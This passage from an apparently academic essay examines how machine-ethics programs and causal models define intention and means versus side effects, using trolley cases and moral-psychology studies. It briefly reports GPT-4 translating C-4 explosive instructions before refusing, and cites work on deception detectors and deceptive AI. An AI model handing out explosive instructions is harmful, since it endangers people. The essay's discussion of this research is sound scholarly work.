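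Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, applied the idea to causal models like those HERA uses. They add a probability for each way the world might be and a utility for each complete outcome. Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if she would not have chosen her action had it been unable to affect that thing.

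The formal test holds some variables at the values they would have if she acted, and checks whether an alternative would then be at least as good. An agent who does *a* intends to affect the variables *O* if some set *O′* that includes *O* meets this condition:

`EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O′ as it would be after a)`

EU is expected utility, and *a′* ranges over a "reference set" of alternatives. The set *O′* must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the condition.

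The following example shows why the test needs larger sets. Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and each death is worth 50 units to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing the deaths one at a time would therefore imply that he intends neither. He loses his reason to plant the bomb only if both were going to die anyway, so he intends both deaths. If he wanted only Rufus dead, the certainty of Rufus's death would be enough to remove that reason, and minimality would exclude Sibella's death.

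Intending to *affect* a variable is different from intending a particular result. A surgeon who performs a dangerous cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require an intended result to be possible and to be the best of the results the agent thinks her action might have.

Which effects count as intended also depends on the alternative used for comparison. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is another job with the same pay that would please his parents.

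### The footbridge at one unit per life

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not model the footbridge, but we can easily apply their definition by hand to the split and bundled equations used earlier for HERA. Suppose the agent loses one unit of value for each death, so pushing is worth −1 and doing nothing −5. To test an outcome, we hold it fixed as it would be after a push and calculate the value of doing nothing. If the result is at least −1, the agent no longer has a reason to push.

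| Encoding | Outcome held fixed | Value of doing nothing | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | The man dies | −6 | No |
| Split | The man blocks the trolley | −1 | Yes |
| Split | The five live | 0 | Yes |
| Bundled | The man fatally blocks the trolley | −1 | Yes |
| Bundled | The five live | 0 | Yes |

In the split encoding, if the man were going to die anyway, six people would die if the agent did nothing, so the agent would have even more reason to push and the man's death is unintended. If his body were going to block the trolley anyway, one person would die whether or not the agent pushed, and the definition treats this tie as enough to make the blocking intended. The death remains unintended when tested as part of a larger set, because any such set that meets the condition also includes the blocking or the survival of the five, either of which meets it alone.

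When a model bundles the death with other effects in a single variable, holding that variable fixed removes the agent's reason to push. Under this test, the agent therefore intends everything the variable represents, including the death.

In Pereira and Saptawijaya's program, the modeller sets the intention label, and changing that label alone could reverse the verdict. Here the intention follows from the agent's values, her alternatives and the causal model, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But the modeller still writes the list of outcomes, which determines whether a program can hold the death fixed without also holding the blocking fixed.

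Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out the same dependence in the loop case. If the model has separate variables for the hit, the death and the trolley's stopping, the agent intends only to hit the man. If the death itself stops the trolley in the model, she intends the death. They conclude that intention is "very much model dependent". They think the second model suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This condition is close to Bennett's loosest criterion of closeness and has the same problem with the footbridge case.

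The definition does distinguish the footbridge from the switch if the model has a variable for the trolley hitting the man. The pusher intends the hit because it blocks the trolley. If the hit on the side track is held fixed and the bystander leaves the switch alone, the outcome is worth −6, so she does not intend the hit. As in the counterfactual logic programs, the verdict on the push then depends on whether the modeller counts being hit as a harm.

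Adding a variable can also change whether an agent counts as intending something else. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. The grades and the job each have a utility of 10, and studying subtracts 1, for a total of 19. If she were certain to get good grades anyway, the job would follow, and not studying would be worth 20. The grades alone therefore meet the condition, so she does not count as intending to get the job, although she wants it as much as the grades. If the modeller adds a variable for her sense of accomplishment and assigns the grades' 10 units to that instead, she does count as intending to get the job, even though nothing about her has changed.

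*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) discusses a related problem in some logics of intention, which imply that anyone who intends one thing also intends whatever it entails, or whatever is necessarily equivalent to it. These logics therefore count side effects as intended. The 2018 definition avoids this. In the split encoding, the man dies exactly when he blocks the trolley, but the pusher intends only the blocking. Separating effects in this way would also clear a doctor who kills patients for transplants, under the contrived split between being dead and not being alive.

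The calculation also needs values for some strange situations. In the table, the 0 for the split encoding is the value of a world where nobody pushes, nothing blocks the trolley and all six people live. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, raises this problem with a man who bombs his own plane for the insurance. Ashton asks whether the man should get the value of a payout in an impossible world where the insurer pays but the plane never explodes and, if so, whether the utility function already contains causal information.

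### Harms that the agent wants or relies on

Considering an agent's preferences can reveal some bad motives that purely causal tests miss. Suppose the bystander at the switch hates the man on the side track and gains 1 unit from his death, so that diverting the trolley is worth +1. Doing nothing would be worth −4 if his death were certain and 0 if the five were certain to survive. It would be worth as much as diverting only if both outcomes were certain, so she intends both. The rules of Berreby and colleagues would treat her like any other bystander.

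The bystander's hateful motive may not make it wrong to divert the trolley. In *Intention and Genocide*, Kamm (2025) imagines soldiers who set off a bomb that is necessary and proportionate for their country's defence, but only to destroy part of an ethnic group. Kamm condemns their intention but thinks the act is still permissible, because the facts that justify it still hold. On that view, the bystander may turn the trolley, and a program with an intention clause would wrongly forbid it.

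Kamm also criticizes a common philosophical test for intention, under which an agent intends an outcome if its absence would give her some reason not to act. Suppose a military facility is worth bombing only because people grieving for the civilians killed in the attack will be slow to rebuild it. The attackers would call off the bombing if the civilians were going to survive, so the test counts the deaths as intended. Kamm thinks this is a mistake, since the attackers bomb *because* the deaths will occur, not *in order to* cause them.

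The 2018 definition has the same flaw, if it is one. Suppose keeping the facility out of use is worth 10 and the deaths are worth −1, so bombing is worth 9. Not bombing is worth less than 9 if only the destruction is held fixed, because without the grief people would rebuild, or if only the deaths are held fixed, because the facility would still stand. Holding both fixed makes not bombing worth 9 too, so under this definition the attackers intend both.

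Kamm's remedy is to ask a further question, whether the attackers would take an easy, risk-free step to kill the civilians if they unexpectedly survived. If not, the deaths were only a condition of the bombing. This test resembles Foot's crowbar test, and William Fitzpatrick's caution about that test also applies to Kamm's. A program could apply Kamm's test by adding a second decision to the model. The test would not change the result for the pusher.

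Ashton has the opposite concern, that these definitions excuse too much. Under both the 2015 and the 2018 definition, the man who bombs his plane does not directly intend to kill the passengers, but English law can still treat him as a murderer if he knew their deaths were virtually certain. Ashton therefore adds a definition of oblique intent, which covers a side effect if its probability is above a chosen threshold, either overall or supposing the plan succeeds. The second option covers a bomber whose device has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. Oblique intent may suit criminal law, but including it in an intention clause would also condemn the bystander at the switch, as Sidgwick's definition does.

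### Making an alternative cause the same outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the 2018 definition. In its basic version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for her if it were certain to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were sure to burn anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

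They object mainly to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule that an intended result must be the best one possible. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and earns a reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the algorithm an even higher reward, although the algorithm can't cause this. The 2018 rule clearly gets the cases backwards, because it implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only when he falls asleep, and not when its recommendations keep him watching.

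Ward and colleagues fix this by testing outcomes in particular circumstances. They hold the watching fixed only where it is part of the algorithm's reason for choosing its recommendations, and they use the smallest set of circumstances that will do. They prove that an agent can then intend only outcomes that its decision causes, according to its own model of the world, and that every intended outcome lies on a causal path from the decision to something the agent values.

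The second result does not settle whether the pusher intends the death. The death lies on such a path because the agent assigns it a value of −1. The footbridge example has only one set of circumstances, so the refined definition gives the same results as the table.

The first result creates a difficulty when the victim would have died anyway. Suppose a model of the shipwrecked sailors' case includes only whether the cabin boy dies, and he dies whatever the crew do. In that model, the crew can't intend to cause his death, even though they kill him to eat him. The modeller could add a variable for his being dead in time to feed them, which they would intend. Lindner and colleagues' planner does not have this difficulty.

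### Testing learning agents and language models

Because a machine's preferences are hard to read, Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. An observer fixes an outcome and watches whether the system changes what it does. The behavioural and preference-based definitions agree if the system would choose the best policy under every such intervention and would abandon its original policy whenever an alternative is equally good.

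The behavioural test has been applied to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a player runs through a level to collect a coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the far end kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of them. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for the agents' behaviour. Agents trained with coins in varied places did change course, so by this test they intended to get the coin.

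They then prompted GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, to make a user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and then stopped. If the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey". This suggests that the test can detect means as well as ends.

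A medical example is harder to interpret. A user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help. But the added sentence fixes three outcomes together: the user has sought help, help is coming, and paramedics will soon take over. The experimenter chooses which outcomes to bundle when writing the prompt, much as a modeller does when building a model.

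The test seems to give the wrong result in another case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was certain, so a simple reading of the test implies that it had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach him. Or it may have understood all along, and the added sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

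The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because one concerns the model's beliefs and the other its goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the general point that an observer can usually guess an animal's drives and infer its beliefs, but both are uncertain in a language model, so the same behaviour fits many combinations. Ward and colleagues accept that the observer's causal model has to match the system's own.

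*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn which actions are rewarded without learning a causal model of the world. It suggests that they might still meet a legal definition of intention, since training makes them favour actions that bring a result about, but acknowledges that this may require a looser idea of belief. It also quotes a simpler legal test, under which people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. The pusher does not intend the man's death under that test either, because the push would not fail if the man survived.

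*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to algorithm design. It counts an outcome as intentional if causing that outcome is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This avoids guessing at a machine's beliefs, but someone still has to describe the outcome the designers chose the structure to cause.

In *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, Compagno and Zennaro (2026) object to putting an agent's intentions or utilities inside the causal model. They argue that this treats the agent as one more mechanism, and that linking effects back to the action creates a loop. The objection about loops does not seem to apply to Ward and colleagues, whose graphs have no loops and no variable for intention.

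Their own method compares what would happen without the agent with what happens after she intervenes, and identifies the variable that her action responds to. Smokers would stop if smoking gave no pleasure but would carry on if it left no tar in their lungs, so the tar is not their aim. The agent need not be rational or choose the best action, but she must know the true causal structure. In the footbridge case, an experimenter could make the man's death impossible and see whether the agent still pushed him. She would in the split encoding, but in the bundled one, preventing the death would also let the trolley through, so she would have no reason to push.

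## How people describe the same actions

A test for means or intentions can give the opposite result in the footbridge case if the modeller represents the blocking of the trolley separately from the man's death. Ordinary moral judgement might show which representation is better, and designers such as Pereira and Saptawijaya already appeal to it.

People can reach the same verdict while describing the action differently. Someone who condemns the push may think of the collision and the death as one event, may object to the collision itself, or may recoil from the push. Psychologists have collected many verdicts, but these rarely show which description a person had in mind.

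### A man's body or a heavy object

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, reported answers from about 5,000 people in 120 countries who visited the Moral Sense Test website between September 2003 and January 2004. Each person read three dilemmas and a control story with an option that harmed nobody, and judged whether an act in each story was morally permissible. The researchers excluded the 2.7% who failed the control. They compared only each person's first answer, so that one story could not influence the answer to another.

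| Agent | Act | What stops or slows the train | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | Turns the train towards one person on a side track | Nothing: it leaves the main track | 89% |
| Frank | Shoves a heavy man off a footbridge | The man's body | 11% |
| Ned | Turns the train temporarily onto a side track where a man is standing | The man's body | 56% |
| Oscar | Turns the train temporarily onto a side track where a man is standing | A heavy object behind the man | 72% |

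Denise faces the switch case and Frank the footbridge case. People respond to the two very differently, but comparing them doesn't isolate the distinction between means and side effects, because Frank also touches his victim and exposes him to a new danger, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. The other two stories, which match Mikhail's pair of loop cases, remove these differences. Both agents throw a switch, but only Ned needs the train to hit the man.

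The gap of 16 percentage points between Ned and Oscar is statistically secure but small. How it bears on the closeness problem depends on how participants saw the collision:

| How a participant sees the collision | Ned | Oscar |
|---|---|---|
| As one event with the death | Uses a bad means | Causes a side effect |
| As separate from the death and not bad in itself | Uses a neutral means | Causes a side effect |
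| As separate from the death but wrong in itself | Uses a bad means | Causes a side effect |

People who applied the means clause to the second description would treat Ned and Oscar alike. The gap is therefore evidence that some participants did not think this way, and it counts against the strict view of Finnis and Grisez as an account of ordinary judgement. But the first description (the bundled encoding) and the third (a split encoding in which the modeller also lists something like Mikhail's battery as a wrong) both predict the gap. An experiment could distinguish between them by telling participants that the man will certainly be unhurt. Ned's means would then be bad only on the third description.

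The wording of the stories doesn't help to separate them either. Both describe throwing the switch as "killing the man", which ties the death to the act before participants have thought about the collision. Ned's story also introduces a heavy object before revealing that the object is a man. This is close to the pusher's excuse that he just needed something heavy on the track, and may have made some participants more lenient.

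Most participants allowed Ned to throw the switch. This conflicts with programs that forbid it, such as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's and the original one by Pereira and Saptawijaya, who relied on surveys with the opposite result. A program that allowed both Ned and Oscar to act would match the majority's judgment in each case, but it would not reproduce the difference between the two cases.

It is also unclear how many individuals draw the distinction. When the same person judged both cases in one session, only 5.8% gave different answers. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the stories looked so similar that people repeated their first answer. Many people may instead have seen the cases together and decided that the difference doesn't matter. The researchers later contacted people who had judged only one case, either allowing Oscar's act or rejecting Ned's. After an average of 20 weeks,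 207 of them judged the other case, and a third ended up allowing Oscar's act but not Ned's.

The verdicts varied little between groups. Hauser and colleagues grouped participants by nationality, religion, age, education and similar traits, and found a significant gap between Denise and Frank in all 33 groups large enough for their main test. Participants who had studied moral philosophy separated Ned from Oscar somewhat more (53% and 78%) than those who had not (57% and 70%), although a comparison of people who had judged both cases found no reliable difference. However, the sample is weak evidence about other cultures, because about 84% of those who judged Denise or Frank first were from the United States and the Indian group had only 24 people.

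### The effect of touching the victim

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, compared harm used as a means with harm caused as a side effect in six pairs of stories. The 332 participants rated each act on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In one pair, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, so that the collision slows it down. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar to a side track but also drops a man off a footbridge into its new path. In both stories, the boxcar hits the man, and the agent never touches him.

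On average, participants rated Dennis's act half a point more permissible than Evan's, and they also rated the side-effect version more permissible in the other five pairs. The standardised effect size (d) expresses a difference relative to the spread of answers, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.70, and only one pair, about a burning, exceeded 0.3.

In a third version of the boxcar story, Frank pushes the man off the footbridge with his hands. Participants rated this 1.07 points less permissible than Evan's lever. Touching the victim therefore made about twice as much difference as using him, even though Frank and Evan rely on the man's body in the same way.

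Feltz and May (2017), in *The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition*, combined 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. They found that people judge harm used as a means more harshly than harm caused as a side effect. The standardised difference was 0.87 in studies that gave each case to different people. In studies with yes-or-no answers, the odds of a participant accepting the act were nearly five times as high when the harm was a side effect (log odds ratio 1.59). The corresponding odds ratio is about 65 for Denise and Frank but only 2 for Oscar and Ned.

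Feltz and May call the overall difference small, although 0.87 is hard to describe as small. Their more important result is that the size of the effect depends mainly on whether the agent brings about the harm through personal contact. Some studies had failed to find the effect, especially when there was no contact.

Joshua Greene's *Pushing moral buttons* (2009) reports experiments in which the influence of the agent's intention depends on personal force, and vice versa. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* notes that Greene's group and Cushman's both rejected the idea that double effect alone explains the difference between the classic cases.

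A later review, *Solving the Trolley Problem* (Greene, 2016), describes the effect of using someone as a means as relatively weak when no personal force is involved. Greene also admits that these two factors together leave some results unexplained. For example, participants judge a loop case differently from footbridge cases in which the agent works a switch instead of pushing.

That last result makes it hard to choose an encoding by matching people's answers. In the loop and in these versions of the footbridge, a man's body stops the trolley and nobody pushes him. All these cases fail the means clause if the modeller treats the collision and the death as one effect, and all of them pass if the modeller separates the two and counts only the death as bad. Neither encoding reproduces the difference in people's ratings.

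The footbridge is therefore a poor case for calibrating a means clause. A program that rejects the push agrees with 89% of Hauser's participants, but many of them may have been responding to the shove itself, which most double-effect encodings don't count as wrong. Lindner and colleagues gave pushing itself a value of −1, which happens to fit the data better.

### What people say when asked to explain

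If people could state the rule they follow, a modeller could adopt it. Hauser and colleagues asked 597 participants who had judged Denise's act permissible but not Frank's to explain the difference. They set aside 267 answers that were blank or relied on facts not in the story. Of the other 330 participants, 30% gave a sufficient explanation. The share was 41% among those who had read moral philosophy and 27% among the rest. People who had judged Ned's and Oscar's acts differently gave only 23 usable explanations, three of which were sufficient.

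The standard for a sufficient explanation was generous, since it only had to correctly identify any factual difference between the stories and give that difference as the reason. Insufficient explanations included remarks such as "It was a gut feeling" and answers that justified one verdict by counting lives and the other by saying that killing is wrong, without explaining why the principle had changed.

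One explanation the researchers accepted as factually correct is that the man's death on the footbridge is a necessary means to saving the five. But in Frank's story, the only way to stop the train is to drop a very heavy weight in its path, so the man's weight is necessary but his death is not, as the pusher would say in his defence. The coders had in effect accepted the bundled description, which doesn't separate his death from the use of his weight. If they had required a distinction that Foot's objection doesn't defeat, the share of sufficient explanations might have been lower still.

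Hauser and colleagues also describe Ned and Oscar in two ways, first as cases that differ in whether *battery* is an intended means, and then as the intended-harm and foreseen-harm cases. The first description is accurate without any rule about closeness, but the second is accurate only if being hit by the train is itself a harm or is close enough to one.

Cushman and colleagues compared participants' explanations of judgments that followed three moral principles. Participants gave a sufficient reason 81% of the time when they had judged a harmful action worse than a harmful omission, and 60% of the time when they had judged harm by physical contact worse than harm without it. The figure was 32% when they had judged harm used as a means worse than harm caused as a side effect. In 22% of the explanations for this third principle, participants said they were unsure how to justify their answers,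 and in 17% they said they no longer saw a moral difference between the two cases.

In 29% of the explanations for means and side effects, participants appealed to facts that were not in the story or said they had made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button. Some assumed that the harm would not happen, although the story said it would. Hauser's participants also added assumptions, such as that a man's body cannot stop a train. Cushman and colleagues think that participants invented at least some of these explanations afterwards to cover for being unable to justify their answers. Others may be honest reports of what participants had pictured. In that case, people were judging their own versions of the story, and a program given the published story would be solving a different problem. Greene's 2009 experiments included a way to control for such real-world expectations.

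Failing to state a principle doesn't prove that someone lacks one. Mikhail, a co-author of the Hauser study, thinks the grammar of moral judgement is unconscious. Chappell could say that competent observers need only recognise an intentional killing, without being able to define one. Both replies are reasonable, but a modeller still has no stated rule to copy and has to infer one from patterns of verdicts, which so far fit more than one description.

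### Testing the structure of a plan

A more direct approach is to ask people about the parts of an action instead of whether it was permissible. *The Mental Representation of Human Action* (Levine, Leslie and Mikhail, 2018) develops a way to do this with Mikhail's act trees. A researcher draws a tree as a hypothesis about how people represent a story, then tests it with a series of questions about the language people would use to describe the action.

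Levine and colleagues report six studies. In the first, participants' answers supported the trees proposed for two classic dilemmas. The researchers used the next three to investigate results that the hypothesis had not predicted. In the fifth, they applied the method to a less familiar case to show how it could settle disagreements about the structure of an action. They used the sixth to argue that the method captures people's representations better than a rival method does.

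Such trees are the right kind of evidence for choosing an encoding, because anyone who makes one must decide which events are separate and which lie on the path to the goal. In Mikhail's tree for the footbridge, the man's death branches off from the collision. If people represent the case that way, they use a split encoding, and they must object to the push for some reason other than that the death is a means. If they put the death on the main line, they are closer to the bundled encoding.

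The most useful questions for the closeness problem would ask about the collision and the death separately. Researchers could ask whether Frank shoved the man so that the train would hit him, and whether he shoved him so that the man would die. They could also ask whether Frank stopped the train by using the man's body or by killing him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked a question of this kind, but only about versions of the switch case.

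The ambiguity that Thomson noticed could still make the answers hard to interpret. Someone who says that Frank stopped the train "by killing the man" might be referring to the man's death or only to the shove. Asking that person what Frank would have done if the man had survived would help show which they meant.

Cushman and Young (2011) give some reason to think that people's descriptions of actions do not come entirely from their moral views. They found that the distinction between means and side effects also affects how people represent situations that have nothing to do with morality. Their evidence suggests that the distinction influences moral judgement through these nonmoral representations. On this account, people first work out the structure of an action with general-purpose abilities and then judge it.

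If that is right, researchers could study how people divide up events by using cases that have no victim. Suppose someone drops a sandbag in front of the trolley, and the bag stops it and bursts. Participants could say whether the bag's stopping the trolley and its bursting are one event or two, and whether the agent meant the bag to burst. Most people would probably say they are two events, since the bursting is no use to anyone. Describing the man's case the same way would favour the split encoding, so this more neutral procedure might lead a program to permit the push that most people condemn.

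### When disapproval changes the description

The best-known evidence that moral views influence how people describe actions is a 2003 experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. Participants read about a company executive who adopts a programme to increase profits, knowing that it will also affect the environment. He says that he cares only about the profits. People tend to say that he harmed the environment intentionally when the programme harms it, but that he did not help it intentionally when the programme helps it. His stated motive is the same in both stories. Psychologists call this asymmetry the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

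The result is unusually robust. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a large project testing whether findings hold up across samples and settings, repeated the experiment. The effect size was 1.75, compared with 1.45 in the original, according to *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. A separate project on the reproducibility of experimental philosophy also replicated the result in 2018. Both effect sizes are much larger than the 0.15 to 0.70 that Cushman and colleagues found for means and side effects, but the experiments asked different questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

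By Foot's definition, the executive does not strictly intend the damage, because it is neither his goal nor a way of making money. He intends it only obliquely. If a modeller used people's answers to fill in the intention clause, some foreseen side effects would count as intended because they were bad, and double effect would lose the distinction between intended and foreseen effects that it depends on.

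For example, suppose a modeller of the footbridge case cannot decide whether to apply Pereira and Saptawijaya's label for an intentional killing to the push, and so asks a thousand people whether the pusher killed the man intentionally. Most of them think the push is wrong, which makes them more likely to say yes. The modeller adds the label, and the program forbids the push, in agreement with public opinion. This agreement would not be evidence that the program had explained anything, because the public's view that the push is wrong may be why the label was added.

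Knobe's result leaves open the possibility that some human descriptions are usable. In ordinary English, doing something "intentionally" can mean doing it knowingly and without caring, which is broader than intending it as an end or a means. Asking what the agent acted *in order to* achieve would be closer to Foot's definition. Cushman and Young's findings also suggest that how people describe an action influences how they judge it morally, and the influence could run in both directions. A modeller would need to show that disapproval doesn't sway the answers to a particular question before treating them as a neutral standard.

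Asking what the agent knew would not avoid the difficulty, because disapproval may affect judgements about what he foresaw as well as what he intended. In 2010, James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter used Knobe's stories but asked whether the executive knew what would happen. Participants were more willing to say he knew about the harmful side effect than about the helpful one.

Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, tries to represent this influence formally. The theory, developed by the psychologist Kurt Gray and others, holds that people understand every moral situation as an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. Varshney writes it as a causal model in which perceived wrongness depends on the agent's intention and the victim's suffering. To account for the Knobe effect, Varshney adds a link from suffering back to intention, so that observing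 a bad outcome leads people to attribute more intention to the agent. With this link, and another between agency and vulnerability, the diagram is no longer an ordinary causal model.

The idea of evidence does not sufficiently justify the extra link. People can infer a cause from its effect in any ordinary causal model, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever. Knobe's result is puzzling because participants draw different conclusions even though both stories state the executive's motive. Varshney recognises that the inference persists when people are told what the agent intended, but offers no new experiments to explain why.

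Gray's template would also be a poor guide to encoding the footbridge case. It has a single link for the harm that the agent does to the victim, so it can't represent the collision, the blocking of the trolley and the death separately. The bystander who diverts the trolley fits the template as well as the pusher does, since she also causes a man's death. The template could distinguish them only by how intentional each one's action seems, and disapproval can distort that judgement.

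Varshney suggests that language models could turn a story into such a formal description by identifying its agents, victims and causes and estimating the degree of each. The models could also take on a persona to reflect how a particular group sees the case. This would save modellers much work, but a language model that reproduced a group's perceptions would also reproduce the effect of that group's disapproval. If it labelled the push an intentional killing, a modeller would still need to find out whether the label came from the structure of the pusher's plan or from people's dislike of what he did.

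## Modelling rules that limit the choice of description

Since people's judgements don't single out one encoding, designers might instead agree on rules for writing encodings. The table below indicates how much those rules would have to settle. It lists five published tests' verdicts on the footbridge push when only the man's death has a negative value. In the last column, the blocking and the death are separate, and the man's body also has its own name.

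| Test | Bundled | Split | Split, body named separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berreby and colleagues: did a harmful event do the saving? | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord: are the others still saved if we delete the man? | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| Lindner and colleagues' planner: are they still saved if we delete his death from the plan? | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
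| HERA: are they still saved if we set his death to false? | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner: would the agent still push if his death were certain anyway? | Forbids | Permits | Permits |

The bundled entries for Berreby and colleagues and for the planner are published results, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's published model is close to the split encoding. The other entries were derived by hand. The planner's row leaves out the −1 that its designers assigned to pushing.

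All five tests forbid the push in the bundled encoding and permit it once the body has its own name. They disagree only about the plain split encoding, where only the test that deletes the victim still forbids the push.

### Why two correct verdicts prove little

Designers often demonstrate a double-effect program by giving it one encoding of the switch case and one of the footbridge case, and getting the usual verdicts. This is weak evidence, because a modeller can bundle the switch case too:

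`trolley kills man on side track := throw switch`

`five die := not (trolley kills man on side track)`

HERA's test now forbids the bystander to throw the switch, because setting the killing to false also makes the five die. When each case can be given either a bundled or a split encoding, the same test can produce all four pairs of verdicts (derived by hand), including one that permits the push and forbids the switch, the opposite of the usual pair. Getting the usual pair therefore shows only that some choice of encodings produces it.

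The evidence is somewhat better when one set of conventions covers both cases, as in the 2015 model by Berreby and colleagues, where every crash is the same kind of event. A harder test would be to fix the conventions first and then apply them to cases that were not used to choose them.

### Five candidate rules

- Independence rule: don't use separate variables for facts that are logically related.
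- Coarse rule: forbid an act if any coarser encoding makes the harm a means.
- Fine rule: permit an act if any finer encoding makes the harm a side effect.
- Foresight rule: treat every inevitable effect that the agent foresees as intended.
- Personal-use rule: forbid a plan that needs a fact about a person if that fact harms the person.

The foresight rule is close to Sidgwick's definition of intention, and the personal-use rule adapts Quinn's idea of direct agency. The next table applies all five rules to Foot's and Thomson's cases and to the two operations that Catholic writers discussed. The results were derived by hand, using HERA's but-for test to determine whether a harm is a means under the first three rules.

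| Rule | Footbridge | Cave | Crushing the skull | Switch | Removing the womb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Permits | Depends on the excuse | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Coarse | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Fine | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Foresight | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Personal-use | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | Permits |

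Most defenders of double effect want to forbid pushing the man and using the dynamite, while permitting turning the switch and removing the womb. They disagree about whether crushing the skull is permissible.

### Keeping variables independent

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) think that there is no uniquely correct set of variables for a causal model, but that modellers can still defend some choices and criticise others. One of their requirements is that values of different variables should not be logically related. If Martha says "hello" loudly, a model should not have one variable for her saying "hello" and another for her saying it loudly. Causal tests set variables separately, but she cannot say "hello" loudly without saying "hello".

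This requirement blocks some bad excuses. A doctor who kills patients for transplants can't pass the means clause by drawing a contrived distinction between a patient's being dead and his not being alive. The requirement also rules out the distinction that excused HERA's lying robot, because Mr Smith can't have a false belief in the story without believing the story.

In the cave, the rule stops the potholers from separating "in small pieces" from "dead". Formal logic doesn't exclude a living man in small pieces, but Halpern and Hitchcock seem to have a broader kind of impossibility in mind. They also doubt that a model should have separate variables for a train being on the left track and being on the right track, since it can't be on both. If this broader kind included medical impossibility, the surgeon could not separate crushing the skull from killing the child either. The modeller would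 then have to choose between kinds of necessity, as Bennett did when he tried to define closeness.

The potholers' milder excuse still holds on any of these readings, because a man can leave a cave mouth alive, so "out of the opening" and "dead" are independent. "On the track" and "dead" are also independent, so the pusher is excused too.

Some of Halpern and Hitchcock's other advice also favours the pusher. They describe a homeowner whose front door is stuck and opens only with a solid push. A variable with two values, for a solid push or no push, is enough at first. If the modeller adds an alarm that any push sets off, the variable needs a third value for a normal push. The planner's single variable for the man on the footbridge likewise needs a third value, for landing on the track and living. The five survive when the variable takes that value.

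Halpern and Hitchcock regard the dispute over whether a push and a hard push are one event or two as a pseudoproblem. They prefer to ask whether a model describes the effects of interventions correctly and without misleading anyone. The bundled model of the footbridge case does badly by that standard. If someone gave the man armour that kept him alive, his weight would still stop the trolley, but the model would predict the deaths of the five because it cannot represent him surviving without the trolley getting through.

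### When a coarse model is faithful to a fine one

Research on causal abstraction makes this complaint precise by studying when a model with few variables correctly summarises a model with many. In a simple case from *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023), researchers can merge several versions of a treatment into one if the outcome never depends on which version someone receives.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe 99 voters whom a campaign tries to influence with two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. A coarse model can replace the 99 votes with three group totals. Roughly, it is faithful if the following holds for every allowed intervention *i*:

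`summary(fine model after i) = coarse model after summary(i)`

The condition holds if the only allowed interventions are running or dropping advertisements. If we could also change the third voter's vote directly, it would be unclear what to change in the coarse model. Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions as those we care about for some reason, and say which differences are inessential is partly "in the eye of the beholder". They also warn against merging variables when settings that look the same in the coarse model lead to different outcomes.

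The bundled footbridge model does this. Its variable "the man fatally blocks the trolley" is false if he stays on the bridge and the five die, but also if he blocks the trolley and survives, in which case the five live. The model is therefore unfaithful if we allow an intervention that saves the man after the push, but faithful if we allow only pushing and not pushing.

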